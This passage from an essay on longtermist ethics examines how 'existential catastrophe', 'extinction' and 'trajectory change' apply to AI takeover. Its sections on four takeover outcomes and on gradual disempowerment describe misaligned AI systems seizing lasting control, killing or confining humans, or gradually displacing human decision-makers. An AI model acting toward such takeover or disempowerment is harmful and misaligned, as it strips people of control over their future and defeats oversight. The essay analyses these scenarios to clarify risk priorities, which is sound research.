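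That term is easier to apply because people can count deaths but can't measure the share of a future's value that an event destroys. Some existential catastrophes, such as Ord's desired dystopias, might also cause no deaths and go unnoticed. Even so, a vague threshold matters little in the clearest cases, because no plausible figure would exclude the subsistence farmers or include the bad law, at least if people assign those futures roughly the values in the table.

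The choice of threshold can matter more when people estimate the total probability of existential catastrophe. Aird doubted that such estimates would change much if the threshold were 75 per cent instead of 99 per cent. Suppose humanity has a 10 per cent chance of extinction, and the only other bad outcome is the comfortable plateau worth 10 units, which counts only under the lower threshold. If the plateau has a 1 per cent chance, existential risk is 11 per cent with the lower threshold and 10 per cent with the higher one, as Aird would expect. If the plateau has a 30 per cent chance, existential risk is 40 per cent with the lower threshold and still 10 per cent with the higher one. The threshold is therefore unimportant only if futures in the disputed range are unlikely, which depends on how far possible futures cluster at the extremes.

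Aird thought a more important ambiguity was that people disagree about what "potential" is and what it means to lose it. The example of the settlers with 30 per cent of the best future shows why. A vague threshold makes it hard to classify futures near the line, but when the baseline is unstated, the same future can count as a large loss or a large gain. Greaves's defence of vagueness applies to the threshold but doesn't justify leaving out the baseline, which people can state in a few words without claiming more precision than they have.

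## Whether AI takeover is extinction, existential catastrophe or trajectory change

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control of the world against people's wishes. A takeover might leave everyone alive, and even one that killed everyone would leave behind intelligent systems that came from Earth. So to classify a takeover, one has to decide whose survival matters and whether the machines' future is worth anything, as well as choose a threshold and a baseline. Those two choices may be enough to classify a disaster in a civilisation run by people.

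### Four outcomes of a takeover

Biological humans may or may not survive a takeover, and whatever controls the future may or may not create much of value. The table classifies the four combinations. "Species extinction" means the end of *Homo sapiens*, "total extinction" means the end of all Earth-originating intelligent life, and "potential" means the potential of all Earth-originating intelligent life.

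| | Much of value | Little of value |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans survive** | *Guardians.* AI systems run the world well for people and for themselves. Neither kind of extinction; potential mostly kept. | *Pandas.* AI systems keep some people alive but do nothing worthwhile with the rest of the future. Neither kind of extinction; potential lost. |
| **Humans die out** | *Successors.* Conscious AI systems kill everyone, then live good lives for a billion years. Species extinction only; potential mostly kept. | *Empty machines.* AI systems without consciousness kill everyone and fill space with factories. Species extinction; total extinction only if the machines don't count as intelligent life; potential lost. |

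*Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a misaligned superintelligent AI (one far more capable than people, with goals they did not intend) that takes power and creates a future of almost no value. The AI conserves *Homo sapiens*, much as people have conserved giant pandas, but the paper still counts this as an existential catastrophe.

The example assumes that the future has almost no value. Suppose instead that the AI leaves the Earth as a reserve for ten billion people, who live happily until the planet becomes uninhabitable, and wastes every other star system it can reach. If value is the total of everyone's happiness, nearly all the potential value is lost. But in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett 2025), a written online discussion, MacAskill suggested that if value has an upper limit of the kind that common sense implies, a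 wonderful society confined to the solar system might already be more than halfway to that limit. The happy reserve would then not be an existential catastrophe, unless losing control of their own future takes away much of what makes people's lives good. A miserable reserve would be an existential catastrophe on either view of value.

On Bostrom's and Ord's broad uses of "humanity", AIs could kill all eight billion people without causing an existential catastrophe, provided they went on to build a good enough civilisation. This may be the hardest classification to accept. If "humanity" means only people and their biological descendants, the killing would destroy humanity's potential completely.

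Whether a takeover is a trajectory change depends on the definition. In Beckstead's sense, all four outcomes are trajectory changes if the future would otherwise have been better or worse. If the term excludes existential catastrophes, only the guardian and successor outcomes can be trajectory changes. For example, if the guardians achieved 80 units of value and people would have achieved 100, the takeover would be a harmful trajectory change but not an existential catastrophe.

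### The Existential Choices Debate Week

From 17 to 23 March 2025, the EA Forum ran a debate that tested how its users classify such cases. Users placed their avatars on a banner to show how strongly they agreed or disagreed with a statement. The statement, set out in Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), was that the next available worker or funder would do more good by making "our extinction" less likely than by "increasing the value of futures where we survive".

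A footnote defined "our" and "we" as Earth-originating intelligent life, on the grounds that most of the future's expected value probably lies in worlds where digital minds (minds that run on computers) matter morally and flourish. Another footnote limited the second option to means other than reducing extinction risk.

In *Announcing*, the post that introduced the week, Tremlett (2025) had already warned that extinction is far narrower than existential risk. Irreversibly bad futures, such as the rule of an immortal dictator, came under the value of the future rather than extinction. After some discussion, Tremlett added a case like that of the successors, in which conscious AI systems live good lives after killing all the humans, and decided that not counting it as extinction was "a feature not a bug". Voters who mainly feared that AI would kill everyone might therefore have a reason to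 vote "disagree", against giving priority to extinction, if they thought this outcome both bad and likely.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was one of the first people to notice the difficulty. In a comment below Tremlett's announcement, he wrote that a misaligned takeover would kill nearly all humans within a century perhaps one time in three. If a takeover has a 30 per cent chance of happening, his estimate implies a 10 per cent chance of a takeover that kills nearly everyone and a 20 per cent chance of one that doesn't. Under the footnote, none of that 30 per cent is extinction if the AI systems last and count as intelligent life. Greenblatt's vote depended on how the organisers wanted to classify the 20 per cent, and Tremlett replied that it was unclear whether to call a takeover extinction or just a worse future.

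Greenblatt also ranked a misaligned takeover as worse than the complete destruction of life on Earth. If the Earth were lifeless, aliens would have about an even chance of settling most of the space that humanity could have reached, and Greenblatt expected their values to be closer to human ones than the AI's would be. Suppose a human future is worth 100 units, an alien one in the same region is worth 40, and a takeover leaves 2. Destroying all life on Earth then leaves an expected 20 units, a loss of 80, while the takeover loses 98. By Greaves's formula, the takeover is worse than the extinction used as the benchmark, even if every human survives. Unlike the distant aliens in Greaves's example, whom humanity never affected, these aliens do not cancel out, because the AI takes their place. The ranking is very speculative, since nobody knows whether such aliens exist or what they would value,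 but it does show that human survival doesn't guarantee that a takeover is less bad than extinction.

Another reader, Dan Keys, pointed out that preventing a takeover might be the best way both to avoid extinction and to improve the future. Keys compared it to avoiding a serious car crash, which could kill someone or leave them with a much worse life. Tremlett considered Keys's alternative wording but kept the original, partly because people might already be writing essays about it. Voters were to agree with the statement if they thought most of the value of preventing a takeover came from avoiding extinction, and to disagree if they thought it came from improving the future in some other way, such as more democratic control.

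### How voters read the footnote

Following the footnote, Cotton-Barratt wrote in the discussion thread that existential risk from AI is almost entirely about the value of futures in which "we" survive, "even if all the humans die". On this view, the literal extinction of intelligent life from Earth is mostly a risk from future war. Cotton-Barratt thought AI risk deserved the most attention and so disagreed with the statement. Another user, Robi Rahman, thought this was a mistake and asked whether Cotton-Barratt had read the scale backwards.

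Cotton-Barratt reasoned that most existential risk from AI does not lead to human extinction, though a noticeable fraction does. Even in much of that fraction, intelligence from Earth would continue and could still act in the universe, so the outcome probably would not count as extinction for the purposes of the vote. Cotton-Barratt expected people to call it extinction anyway.

WilliamKiely objected that the footnote "completely changes the meaning" of the statement, because an AI that caused an existential catastrophe and killed all biological humans this century would not count as causing extinction so long as it continued to exist. Kiely therefore ignored the footnote and voted "fairly strongly agree". So two people who both wanted more work on preventing AI takeover could vote on opposite sides, even if they agreed about what a takeover would do.

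Some accepted the footnote but denied that AI systems met its conditions. One voter in the *Discussion Thread* expected that superintelligent AI would soon wipe out humanity and that the AI would not matter morally. Greg Colbourn, a donor and advocate for a global moratorium on advanced AI, argued in the symposium that AI successors probably wouldn't count as "life".

The participants' probability estimates depended partly on whether a surviving AI counts as intelligent life. A user called finm put the chance that all intelligent life from Earth goes extinct this century at much less than 1 per cent, partly because it is hard to imagine an AI catastrophe that no AI survives. Colbourn put the risk at about 90 per cent without a well-enforced moratorium, counting cases where a misaligned AI wipes out the biosphere. Colbourn also thought such a disaster far more likely than most people do, so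 the definition explains only part of the gap. But someone who agreed with Colbourn about the disaster could still give finm's answer by counting the AI as a survivor.

MacAskill estimated a 1 to 5 per cent chance that this century passes a point of no return, after which extinction is certain. In this scenario, people and most other mammals die, no species capable of advanced technology ever evolves again, and all life ends within about a billion years. Another participant, OscarD, noted that this would presumably have to happen without AI as the cause, and before self-sufficient AI systems existed. If so, the estimate would exclude AI takeover, which many people in the debate considered the main danger of the century.

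The organisers displayed the final vote in their wrap-up post, *Best of*. The vote is a poor guide to priorities because "agree" could mean either that preventing the end of all intelligence matters most or, as in Kiely's case, that preventing the end of humans does. MacAskill had predicted on the opening day that few people who properly understood the statement would agree with it, since most AI safety work fell on the other side of the debate.

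A voter in the thread concluded that one could prevent the extinction of intelligent life by creating a misaligned AI that locks in bad values. This is correct under the footnote's definition if the AI is durable enough. Someone who wanted only to maximise the survival of intelligent life would then favour building it. Few people who worry about extinction would accept that, which suggests they care about more than the survival of intelligence.

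### Attempts to repair the question

Tremlett agreed with Kiely that the footnote was becoming a problem and suggested a clarification. A world with morally valuable digital minds, like the successors in the table, would still not count as extinction. But if an AI without consciousness or moral value took over and humans died out, as with the empty machines in the table, that would clearly count as extinction, even if one could call the AI "intelligent life".

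This matches many people's intuitions, but voters would then have needed a view on whether AI systems will be conscious. In the symposium, MacAskill said there was at least an 80 per cent chance that there would be many conscious AIs after a takeover. This surprised David Manheim, who thought systems without consciousness might be simpler to build and more useful. Colbourn doubted that AIs would be conscious, because they share no evolutionary history or biology with people. Finm replied that the last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates was a simple worm. If octopuses are conscious, either that worm was conscious too, in which case consciousness needs only a very basic nervous system, or consciousness evolved more than once.

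The octopus is a good counterexample to the claim that consciousness requires a shared history. It is weaker evidence about computers, because worms, octopuses and people are all made of living cells. So under Tremlett's clarification, MacAskill and Colbourn could agree that machines had killed the same people and still disagree about whether an extinction had happened.

Cotton-Barratt objected to "baking judgements about what's morally valuable into the question". People who believe in objective moral truths might hope to settle such judgments eventually, but people who don't could disagree forever about what counts as extinction. Cotton-Barratt also asked about a takeover by an AI that is worthless apart from a small amount of moral value in one of its components. If any value at all is enough to prevent extinction, a galaxy of otherwise worthless machines would not count as extinction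 as long as one subroutine was slightly happy. If the value has to be substantial, "extinction" needs a threshold, just as "existential catastrophe" does.

The footnote kept its original wording. As an alternative, Cotton-Barratt recommended a typology that MacAskill had posted on the first day of the debate. MacAskill distinguished human extinction, which leaves no humans or descendants of humans, including people uploaded to computers, from total extinction, which leaves no intelligent life from Earth. The typology then lists four things that people could work on:

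- *Future at all.* Make sure that intelligent life from Earth has some future, for instance by preventing a war that would end it.
- *Better human futures.* Improve the futures that people control, for instance through fairer institutions.
- *Better AI futures.* Improve the futures that AI controls, for instance by making it more likely that the AI creates good lives.
- *More human futures.* Make it more likely that people stay in control, for instance by preventing a takeover.

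MacAskill expected more interesting disagreement about which of these should come first than about whether having a future at all should come before the rest. The list is not exhaustive. It sorts futures by who controls them, so the panda case is an AI-controlled future even though it contains people. Preventing that future would count as work on more human futures, while persuading the AI to keep a larger and happier reserve would count as work on better AI futures.

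Cotton-Barratt proposed a vote between two pairs, with "future at all" and "more human futures" on one side and the two kinds of improvement on the other. Preventing a takeover would then count alongside preventing extinction, as Kiely had wanted. Voters who disagreed about AI consciousness would also be voting on the same question, because they could understand it without a theory of consciousness. They would still need one to answer it, because someone who expects AI systems to live wonderful lives has less reason to insist on human control.

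### When people lose control gradually

The typology works best if either people or AI systems are clearly in charge. In gradual disempowerment, AI systems take over more and more of the work and decisions that now depend on people, until people have little influence left. Companies might replace managers because AI makes better decisions, and governments might replace officials and soldiers for similar reasons. Elections could continue even if AI systems wrote every law and no human understood the laws. At some point people would lose control of the future, but there might be no coup and no single decision that anyone recognised as the handover.

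One voter in the *Discussion Thread* considered gradual disempowerment very important, neglected and extremely hard to reduce, because human welfare now seems to depend heavily on people being productive. The voter compared making AI safe to an exam in which a pass would prevent AI from quickly killing everyone, but a flourishing future might require a much higher grade. Another user replied that disempowerment would still end in extinction, only more slowly. If so, it leads to the bottom row of the table. Otherwise, it may end with the guardians or the pandas. People living through it might not know for centuries which outcome to expect.

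Definitions that require an event are especially hard to apply when people lose control gradually. Suppose the future is worth 100 units if people keep or regain control and 5 if they don't. Over ten years, the chance that they keep or regain it falls from 100 per cent to zero in equal steps. The expected value of the future then falls by 9.5 units every year. That is 9.5 per cent of the remaining value in the first year, but about 66 per cent in the last, when only 14.5 units remain. If an existential catastrophe must destroy at least 50 per cent of the remaining expected value, only the last year counts as one, although the expected value fell by the same amount every year.

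As with any gradual decline, one can treat the whole decade as a single catastrophe, here with a loss of 95 per cent. But the size of the loss depends on when one starts counting. If well-informed people could have predicted the entire decline, the future's expected value was already close to 5 before the first company replaced its managers. The loss would then have occurred earlier, perhaps when it became clear that nobody would stop.

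*Beyond Existential Risk* calls the development and deployment of artificial general intelligence a key moment of lock-in, particularly if control passes to AI, whether voluntarily or not. This description fits a treaty or a coup better than a gradual handover through thousands of small delegations, each reversible at the time. Voluntary and involuntary transfers of control could lead to exactly the same future, although an involuntary one sounds more like a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats permanent loss of influence as an endpoint of its own, but this still requires deciding when the loss became permanent. A survey can avoid distinguishing between the outcomes by combining them, as Kestin and Soares (2026) did in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* by asking about "extinction or severe disempowerment".

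### Which definition suits AI risk

MacAskill considered total extinction the cleanest concept for the debate. It works well enough for an asteroid impact, but hardly any AI takeover would meet it, however terrible, unless one first decides that the machines don't count morally. Human extinction is easier to check, because an observer could confirm that the last human had died without knowing whether the machines were conscious. But this definition treats replacement by conscious successors the same as replacement by machines with no experiences, and it excludes takeovers in which humans survive under AI control.

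A definition based on loss of potential groups the pandas with the empty machines, as someone concerned with the long-run future would want. It can also cover gradual disempowerment, as long as a catastrophe may take decades. But it requires all the value judgments that Cotton-Barratt wanted to avoid, including what machine lives are worth and whether human control matters for its own sake. Tremlett's clarification would have brought the same judgments into the narrow definition. So for AI takeover, a definition of extinction cannot reliably both avoid value judgments and pick out the outcomes that longtermists most want to prevent.

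A user quoted on the forum's page for the *Existential Choices Debate Week* doubted that the question was worth debating in public, because few interventions differ predictably in whether they reduce extinction risk or improve the future. The objection is fair for work on preventing a takeover, since success would avert both a future where the AI keeps a few humans alive and one where it replaces humanity with machines that aren't conscious. The definition matters more for work that assumes prevention will fail. A funder who cared only about the survival of the species would pay for research on how to make a misaligned AI spare some people. One who cared about potential might instead pay for work that makes the AI's future more likely to contain conscious beings with good lives, even if no humans survived.

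## What happens to an action's value when the line is moved

Two funders may agree on the probability and value of every possible future but disagree about which ones are existential catastrophes. They should still agree on how much good a project would do, though one might describe it as preventing a catastrophe and the other as improving a future in which humanity survives anyway.

### Splitting an action's effect in two

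*Beyond Existential Risk* gives a formula that separates these two kinds of good. It compares an action, *x*, with a baseline, *b*, in which people waste the time or money they could have spent on *x*. The gain in expected value from *x* is

Δ*EV* = (*P*<sub>*x*</sub> − *P*<sub>*b*</sub>)*K*<sub>*b*</sub> + *P*<sub>*x*</sub>(*K*<sub>*x*</sub> − *K*<sub>*b*</sub>)

The symbols have the following meanings:

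- *P*<sub>*x*</sub> is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if people take the action, and *P*<sub>*b*</sub> is the same probability under the baseline.
- *K*<sub>*x*</sub> is the expected value of the future if people take the action and no catastrophe happens, and *K*<sub>*b*</sub> is the same value under the baseline.

The first product is the action's existential impact, and the second is its trajectory impact. The formula sets the value of a catastrophe at zero, so the future is worth *P*<sub>*b*</sub>*K*<sub>*b*</sub> under the baseline and *P*<sub>*x*</sub>*K*<sub>*x*</sub> with the action. Each value is the area of a rectangle whose width is the probability of avoiding catastrophe and whose height is the value of the future if people avoid it. Existential impact is the strip that the action adds at the side, at the old height, and trajectory impact is the strip it adds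 on top, across the full new width. Either impact can be negative.

The paper's bioterrorism example, which it calls Strong World Government, has one of each sign, since the government would remove a 1 per cent risk of extinction but make the future 5 per cent worse. If refusing it is the baseline and a free civilisation is worth 1, *P*<sub>*b*</sub> is 0.99, *P*<sub>*x*</sub> is 1, *K*<sub>*b*</sub> is 1 and *K*<sub>*x*</sub> is 0.95:

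- Existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01
- Trajectory impact: 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05
- Total: −0.04

Forming the government is therefore a mistake, even though it reduces existential risk as far as possible. The result depends on the assumed figures. If the risk of extinction were above 5 per cent, forming the government would be worthwhile.

How much of an action's effect counts as existential impact is partly a matter of convention. Suppose an action raises both the chance of avoiding catastrophe and the value of the future without one from 0.5 to 1. Expected value rises from 0.25 to 1, a gain of 0.75, which the formula divides into 0.25 of existential impact and 0.5 of trajectory impact. One could equally well measure the increase in value first, at the old probability, which would reverse the two figures. The order matters because 0.25 of the gain arises only when both quantities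 increase, and the formula assigns this joint gain to trajectory impact. In Strong World Government the joint gain is only 0.0005, so the convention hardly matters.

### One action on either side of the line

Suppose humanity has a 20 per cent chance of extinction (worth 0), a 40 per cent chance of ending up like the settlers who stop for good after a few planets (worth 0.3), and a 40 per cent chance of the best future (worth 1). The expected value is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 1, or 0.52.

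*Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that major treaties include clauses requiring later generations to reauthorise them. Suppose such a clause would make people less likely to permanently give up settlement, and so move 10 percentage points of probability from the settlers' future to the best one. The expected value would rise by 0.07, to 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.59. This calculation doesn't require a definition of existential catastrophe.

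Suppose a future counts as an existential catastrophe only if it loses at least 90 per cent of the best attainable value. Extinction is then the only catastrophe. The chance of avoiding it is 0.8 with or without the clause, so the clause has no existential impact. The clause raises the average value of the other futures from 0.52 ÷ 0.8, or 0.65, to 0.59 ÷ 0.8, or 0.7375. The trajectory impact is 0.8 times this rise of 0.0875, or 0.07, which is the clause's entire effect on expected value.

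With a threshold of 50 per cent, the settlers' future also counts as a catastrophe. The action raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 0.4 to 0.5, and the only non-catastrophic future is worth 1 with or without the action. The formula gives an existential impact of 0.1 and no trajectory impact. This overstates the action's value because the formula treats the settlers' future as worthless, so it counts moving from that future to the best one as a gain of 1 instead of 0.7.

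An error of this size can lead to a bad choice. A funder who adopted the broader definition but still valued every catastrophe at zero would prefer the clause to another project with a true gain of 0.08.

### The missing term

The remedy is to give catastrophes a value of their own. Let *L*<sub>*b*</sub> be the average value of a catastrophic future under the baseline, and *L*<sub>*x*</sub> the average with the action. The expected value with the action is then

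*P*<sub>*x*</sub>*K*<sub>*x*</sub> + (1 − *P*<sub>*x*</sub>)*L*<sub>*x*</sub>

and the baseline has the same form. One can get from the baseline to the action in three steps. Change the probability of catastrophe first, while keeping both averages as they were. Each unit of probability that crosses the line gains *K*<sub>*b*</sub> − *L*<sub>*b*</sub>. Then change the average value of the futures without catastrophe, and finally the average value of the catastrophes. Adding up the steps gives

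Δ*EV* = (*P*<sub>*x*</sub> − *P*<sub>*b*</sub>)(*K*<sub>*b*</sub> − *L*<sub>*b*</sub>) + *P*<sub>*x*</sub>(*K*<sub>*x*</sub> − *K*<sub>*b*</sub>) + (1 − *P*<sub>*x*</sub>)(*L*<sub>*x*</sub> − *L*<sub>*b*</sub>)

If every catastrophe is worth zero, both *L*s vanish and this becomes the original formula.

Under the broader definition, the baseline has a 60 per cent chance of catastrophe, made up of 20 points of extinction and 40 points of the settlers' future. The average catastrophe is worth 0.4 × 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or 0.2. With the clause, the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent and the average catastrophe is worth 0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.18. The three terms are:

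- Existential impact: 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = +0.08
- Trajectory impact: 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0
- Change within catastrophe: 0.5 × (0.18 − 0.2) = −0.01

They add up to 0.07, as they should.

The last term is negative because the clause prevents some of the milder catastrophes, which makes extinction a larger share of those that remain. The clause doesn't make any catastrophe worse. Similarly, a class's average mark falls when its best pupil leaves, even though the other pupils' marks haven't dropped.

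Some work, such as improving the futures that AI controls, can have all of its effect through this term. Suppose a takeover has a 30 per cent chance of happening and would leave a future worth 0.01, and some research would raise that value to 0.03 without making a takeover less likely. The gain is 0.3 × 0.02, or 0.006. If a future without a takeover is worth 0.6 on average, that is about as much as cutting the chance of a takeover by one percentage point. But if one values every catastrophe at zero, the research appears to do no good.

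The longer formula also doesn't require us to decide which futures are worth zero. Like the formula from Greaves, it uses only differences in value, so adding the same amount to the value of every future leaves each term unchanged.

### Rules that use only one term

Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. If the average catastrophe is worse than the average future without one, Maxipok ranks actions by their existential impact. It leaves out the other two terms.

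Comparing the treaty clause with a network of refuges shows how the line affects such a rule. The refuges would move 10 percentage points of probability from extinction to the settlers' future, perhaps because survivors of a near-extinction would be too cautious to explore much further. The gain is 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03.

| Action | What counts as a catastrophe | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | Change within catastrophe | Total |
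|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty clause | Extinction only | 0 | +0.07 | 0 | +0.07 |
| Treaty clause | Extinction and the settlers' future | +0.08 | 0 | −0.01 | +0.07 |
| Refuges | Extinction only | +0.065 | −0.035 | 0 | +0.03 |
| Refuges | Extinction and the settlers' future | 0 | 0 | +0.03 | +0.03 |

The clause does more than twice as much good as the refuges wherever the line is drawn. Under Maxipok, though, the refuges rank higher if only extinction counts as a catastrophe, because they raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 80 to 90 per cent, while the clause leaves it at 80. If the settlers' future counts as well, the clause ranks higher, because the refuges only replace one catastrophe with another.

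The refuges have a negative trajectory impact, even though they harm no one, because the first term overvalues the futures they save. It uses 0.65, the average value of all futures without extinction, but the futures the refuges save are worth only 0.3. The second term corrects for the difference. Reporting only the existential impact would make the refuges appear more than twice as valuable as they are.

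Broadening the definition helps Maxipok here, but not in every case. If the clause could move only 2 percentage points of probability, for a gain of 0.014, the refuges would be the better choice by a wide margin. Under the broader definition, following Maxipok would still mean choosing the clause, because the refuges don't raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

Moving the line can also reverse what Maxipok implies about forming a world government. Suppose the government would reduce the future's value by 60 per cent instead of 5. Forming it leaves an expected value of 0.4 and refusing leaves 0.99, so refusing is clearly right. If only a loss of at least 90 per cent counts as a catastrophe, the authoritarian future isn't one, and Maxipok implies that we should form the government because doing so removes the 1 per cent risk of extinction. If the threshold is 50 per cent, forming the government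 is a catastrophe, and Maxipok implies that we should refuse. In the original case, with a 5 per cent loss, no reasonable threshold would make Maxipok give the right answer.

Someone who compares total expected value doesn't have this problem. They multiply the change in each possible future's probability by that future's value, then add up the results. The line isn't part of this calculation. Relabelling a future can change the total only if it leads people to assign that future a different value or probability, as when the funder counted the settlers' future as zero.

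### The survival and flourishing model

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill multiplies the chance that humanity survives this century by the expected value of the future if it does. These two factors correspond to *P* and *K*. In Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) to the essays, MacAskill and Philip Trammell call them *S*, for surviving, and *F*, for flourishing. The model leaves out the chance of surviving later centuries, on the simplifying assumption that nobody can now affect it.

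They assign a value of 0 to total extinction and 1 to a best feasible future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things might go. For illustration, they set the chance of survival, *S*, at 80 per cent and the expected value of the future given survival, *F*, at 10 per cent of the best feasible, which gives an overall expected value of 0.08. Raising *S* by one percentage point adds 0.001, while raising *F* by one point adds 0.008, eight times as much. Making survival certain would add 0.02, while making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would add 0.72, 36 times as much.

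In the model, "surviving" means more than avoiding extinction. If it meant only avoiding a future worth exactly zero, nearly all longtermist work would count as work on flourishing, because even a misaligned AI that took over would probably create something of slight value. Humanity therefore counts as not surviving if the future is practically certain to be worth within 0.1 percentage points of zero. Forethought presents this as a natural way to define "no existential catastrophe" precisely, at least as people use the phrase.

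The line is strict enough that some standard existential catastrophes count as survival. The harsh dictatorship is one of them if it is worth 0.02 on this scale, because the cut-off is 0.001. Measuring losses against expected value doesn't remove the mismatch. If the expected value is 0.08, losing 90 per cent of it leaves 0.008, which is still eight times the cut-off.

Moving the line changes the comparison between the two kinds of work. Suppose the 80 per cent chance of survival consists of a 40 per cent chance of the harsh dictatorship, worth 0.02, and a 40 per cent chance of a freer future, worth 0.18, which average to the model's *F* of 10 per cent. If the dictatorship counts as a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is only 40 per cent, and the futures without one are worth 0.18 on average. Eliminating catastrophe would now add 0.1, and perfecting the other futures would add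 0.328. The scale of flourishing falls from 36 times that of survival to a little over three times, even though only the definition has changed.

This affects the wider argument, which relies heavily on scale. MacAskill and Trammell guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so these roughly cancel out. But anyone who moves the line must also reclassify the people and money already working to prevent dictatorship, which changes the estimate of neglectedness too. Comparing particular projects is safer. A project that moved one percentage point of probability from the harsh dictatorship to the freer future would add 0.0016 under either definition.

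### Takeovers, suffering and the zero point

The line produces some odd results, as noted in a footnote to the model. Some AI takeovers and human coups count as failures to survive, while others only reduce flourishing. For example, a takeover that leaves 0.0005 units of value is a failure to survive, but one that leaves 0.002 is not. Futures full of suffering also count as survival, because their value is far below zero, not near it. Preventing a universe of torture is therefore work on flourishing, whereas preventing an empty universe is work on survival.

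MacAskill and Trammell considered dividing futures by whether humans control them. They rejected this because human control has no clear boundary, and because futures outside human control may be worth a good deal more than zero, which would make the multiplication invalid. They also think some people should try to improve those futures.

A further difficulty arises if, as in Greenblatt's argument, aliens might settle this region if life from Earth died out. Suppose their civilisation would be worth 0.2, and an AI without consciousness keeps them out by filling the region with worthless structures. Life from Earth has then made the universe 0.2 worse than it would have been after extinction. Because that difference isn't close to zero, the takeover counts as survival, and work to prevent it counts as work on flourishing.

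Forethought explicitly avoids winning the argument by "reclassifying" such work. For this comparison, it sets the value of the AI takeover to zero instead, so that the takeover counts as a failure to survive. This correction works for its purpose, but it couldn't replace the original scale in general, because total extinction would then be worth 0.2 on account of the aliens and would count as survival.

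### Which futures a rescue saves

The refuges saved futures that were worse than average. MacAskill and Trammell argue that this may be typical of successful efforts to prevent catastrophe, because a world that needs saving is probably badly run in other ways.

In the supplement's example, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. In the well-run world, the risk of catastrophe is 2 per cent and flourishing is 19 per cent. In the badly run world, the risk is 38 per cent and flourishing is 1 per cent. If people avert a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95 per cent chance that they live in the badly run world, since 38 of every 40 catastrophes happen there. The expected flourishing of the world they have saved is therefore 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 19, or 1.9 per cent. The simple average for the two worlds is 10 per cent, so the supplement concludes that raising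 *S* is worth about a fifth of what it seemed.

The reduction is larger under the model's own definition of *F*, which is an average over worlds that survive. Well-run worlds survive more often, so that average is about 12 per cent, and the value of raising *S* falls to less than a sixth of what it seemed. Averting one percentage point of catastrophe then has an existential impact of about 0.0012 and a trajectory impact of about −0.001, for a net gain of 0.00019.

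There is also an argument in the other direction. Nobody knows how much a given amount of computation could achieve with the best possible algorithms. If it could achieve a great deal, AI may become dangerous more suddenly, which makes a takeover more likely. But each unit of computation could also produce more value in the end, so the worlds where AI takeover is most likely would also be those where preventing it gains the most. MacAskill and Trammell think the effect in the first argument is probably stronger, though they call this debatable. It does seem more general, since bad government could raise the risk of war, engineered pandemics and AI takeover, whereas the point about algorithms applies only to AI.

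## Whether possible futures fall into two groups

Applying Maxipok led to the wrong choice, the refuges over the treaty clause, because humanity might end up with a middling future, worth 30 per cent of the best. If almost every possible future were either nearly worthless or nearly the best, people could improve the long run mainly by making a future in the second group more likely. Applying Maxipok would then lead to much the same choices as a full calculation of expected value.

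Bostrom proposed Maxipok, short for maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", as a guide for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he had told utilitarians to make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". In 2013 he was more cautious and described Maxipok as at best a rule of thumb.

### Beckstead's objection and Bostrom's reply

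Beckstead set out the argument for putting existential risk first in six steps:

1. The expected size of humanity's future influence is astronomically great.
2. If so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great.
3. If so, what matters most is to maximise humanity's long-term potential.
4. Some actions would reduce existential risk by an amount that is not ridiculously small.
5. If humanity's potential matters most and such actions exist, the best action depends mainly on how much each one reduces existential risk.
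6. Therefore, the best action depends mainly on how much each one reduces existential risk.

Beckstead accepted that long-run effects matter most but doubted step 5. Bostrom had argued that reducing existential risk does more good than speeding up development or providing proximate benefits. Beckstead found those arguments fairly plausible, but they don't show that reducing existential risk does more good than other trajectory changes.

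Suppose better social norms would make the whole future one millionth better. Preventing certain extinction would do a million times as much good, but people rarely have the chance to do that. They might instead choose between reforming the norms and cutting the risk of extinction by one in ten million. The reform would then do about ten times as much good.

Beckstead therefore proposed replacing "reduce existential risk" with "change our development trajectory" in steps 4 to 6. The new conclusion still covers preventing an existential catastrophe, which is a trajectory change in Beckstead's sense. It is more plausible than the old conclusion but less focused.

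In the emailed reply, Bostrom objected that one can always make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it. Weakened far enough, it becomes "do what is best", which nobody can dispute but which doesn't help anyone decide what to do. He thought a useful principle has to take account of what the world is like. Many trajectory changes already count as existential risks, he wrote, and that concept is most useful if likely futures "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. If many equally plausible futures vary continuously in value, people need a more complicated calculation.

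Bostrom gave two reasons to expect possible futures to divide sharply into two groups. Extinction is nearly all or nothing, and many sufficiently good civilisations might move ever closer to the best possible course. But he conceded that in some scenarios global values and coordination might vary more or less continuously, and affect the long-term outcome to a corresponding degree.

Beckstead agreed that the answer depends largely on whether civilisations that survive long enough converge on something close to the best outcome. Without high confidence that they do, we can't conclude from the size of the future alone that reducing existential risk should come first.

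Small trajectory changes are hard to predict, so Beckstead thought that people aiming for them have more reason to do broad work, such as improving education, science and political systems. Bostrom replied that Maxipok doesn't imply a preference for direct methods like asteroid defence, because better schools might turn out to be the best way to reduce existential risk.

### Dichotomy and a precise version of Maxipok

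*Beyond Existential Risk*, which MacAskill wrote with Guive Assadi, turns Bostrom's remark into a definite claim called Dichotomy. The claim is about the difference that intelligent life originating with humans makes to the value of the universe. According to Dichotomy, this difference is very strongly bimodal across possible futures, "no matter what actions we take". This means that there is a significant chance of little or no value, a significant chance of high value, and hardly any chance of anything in between.

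The paper also defines Maxipok precisely, as the claim that in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-run future, any action that is near-best on overall impact is also close to near-best on existential impact. Existential impact is the part of an action's value that comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. "Near-best" could mean achieving 90 per cent of the largest possible impact, and "close to near-best" could mean 88 per cent.

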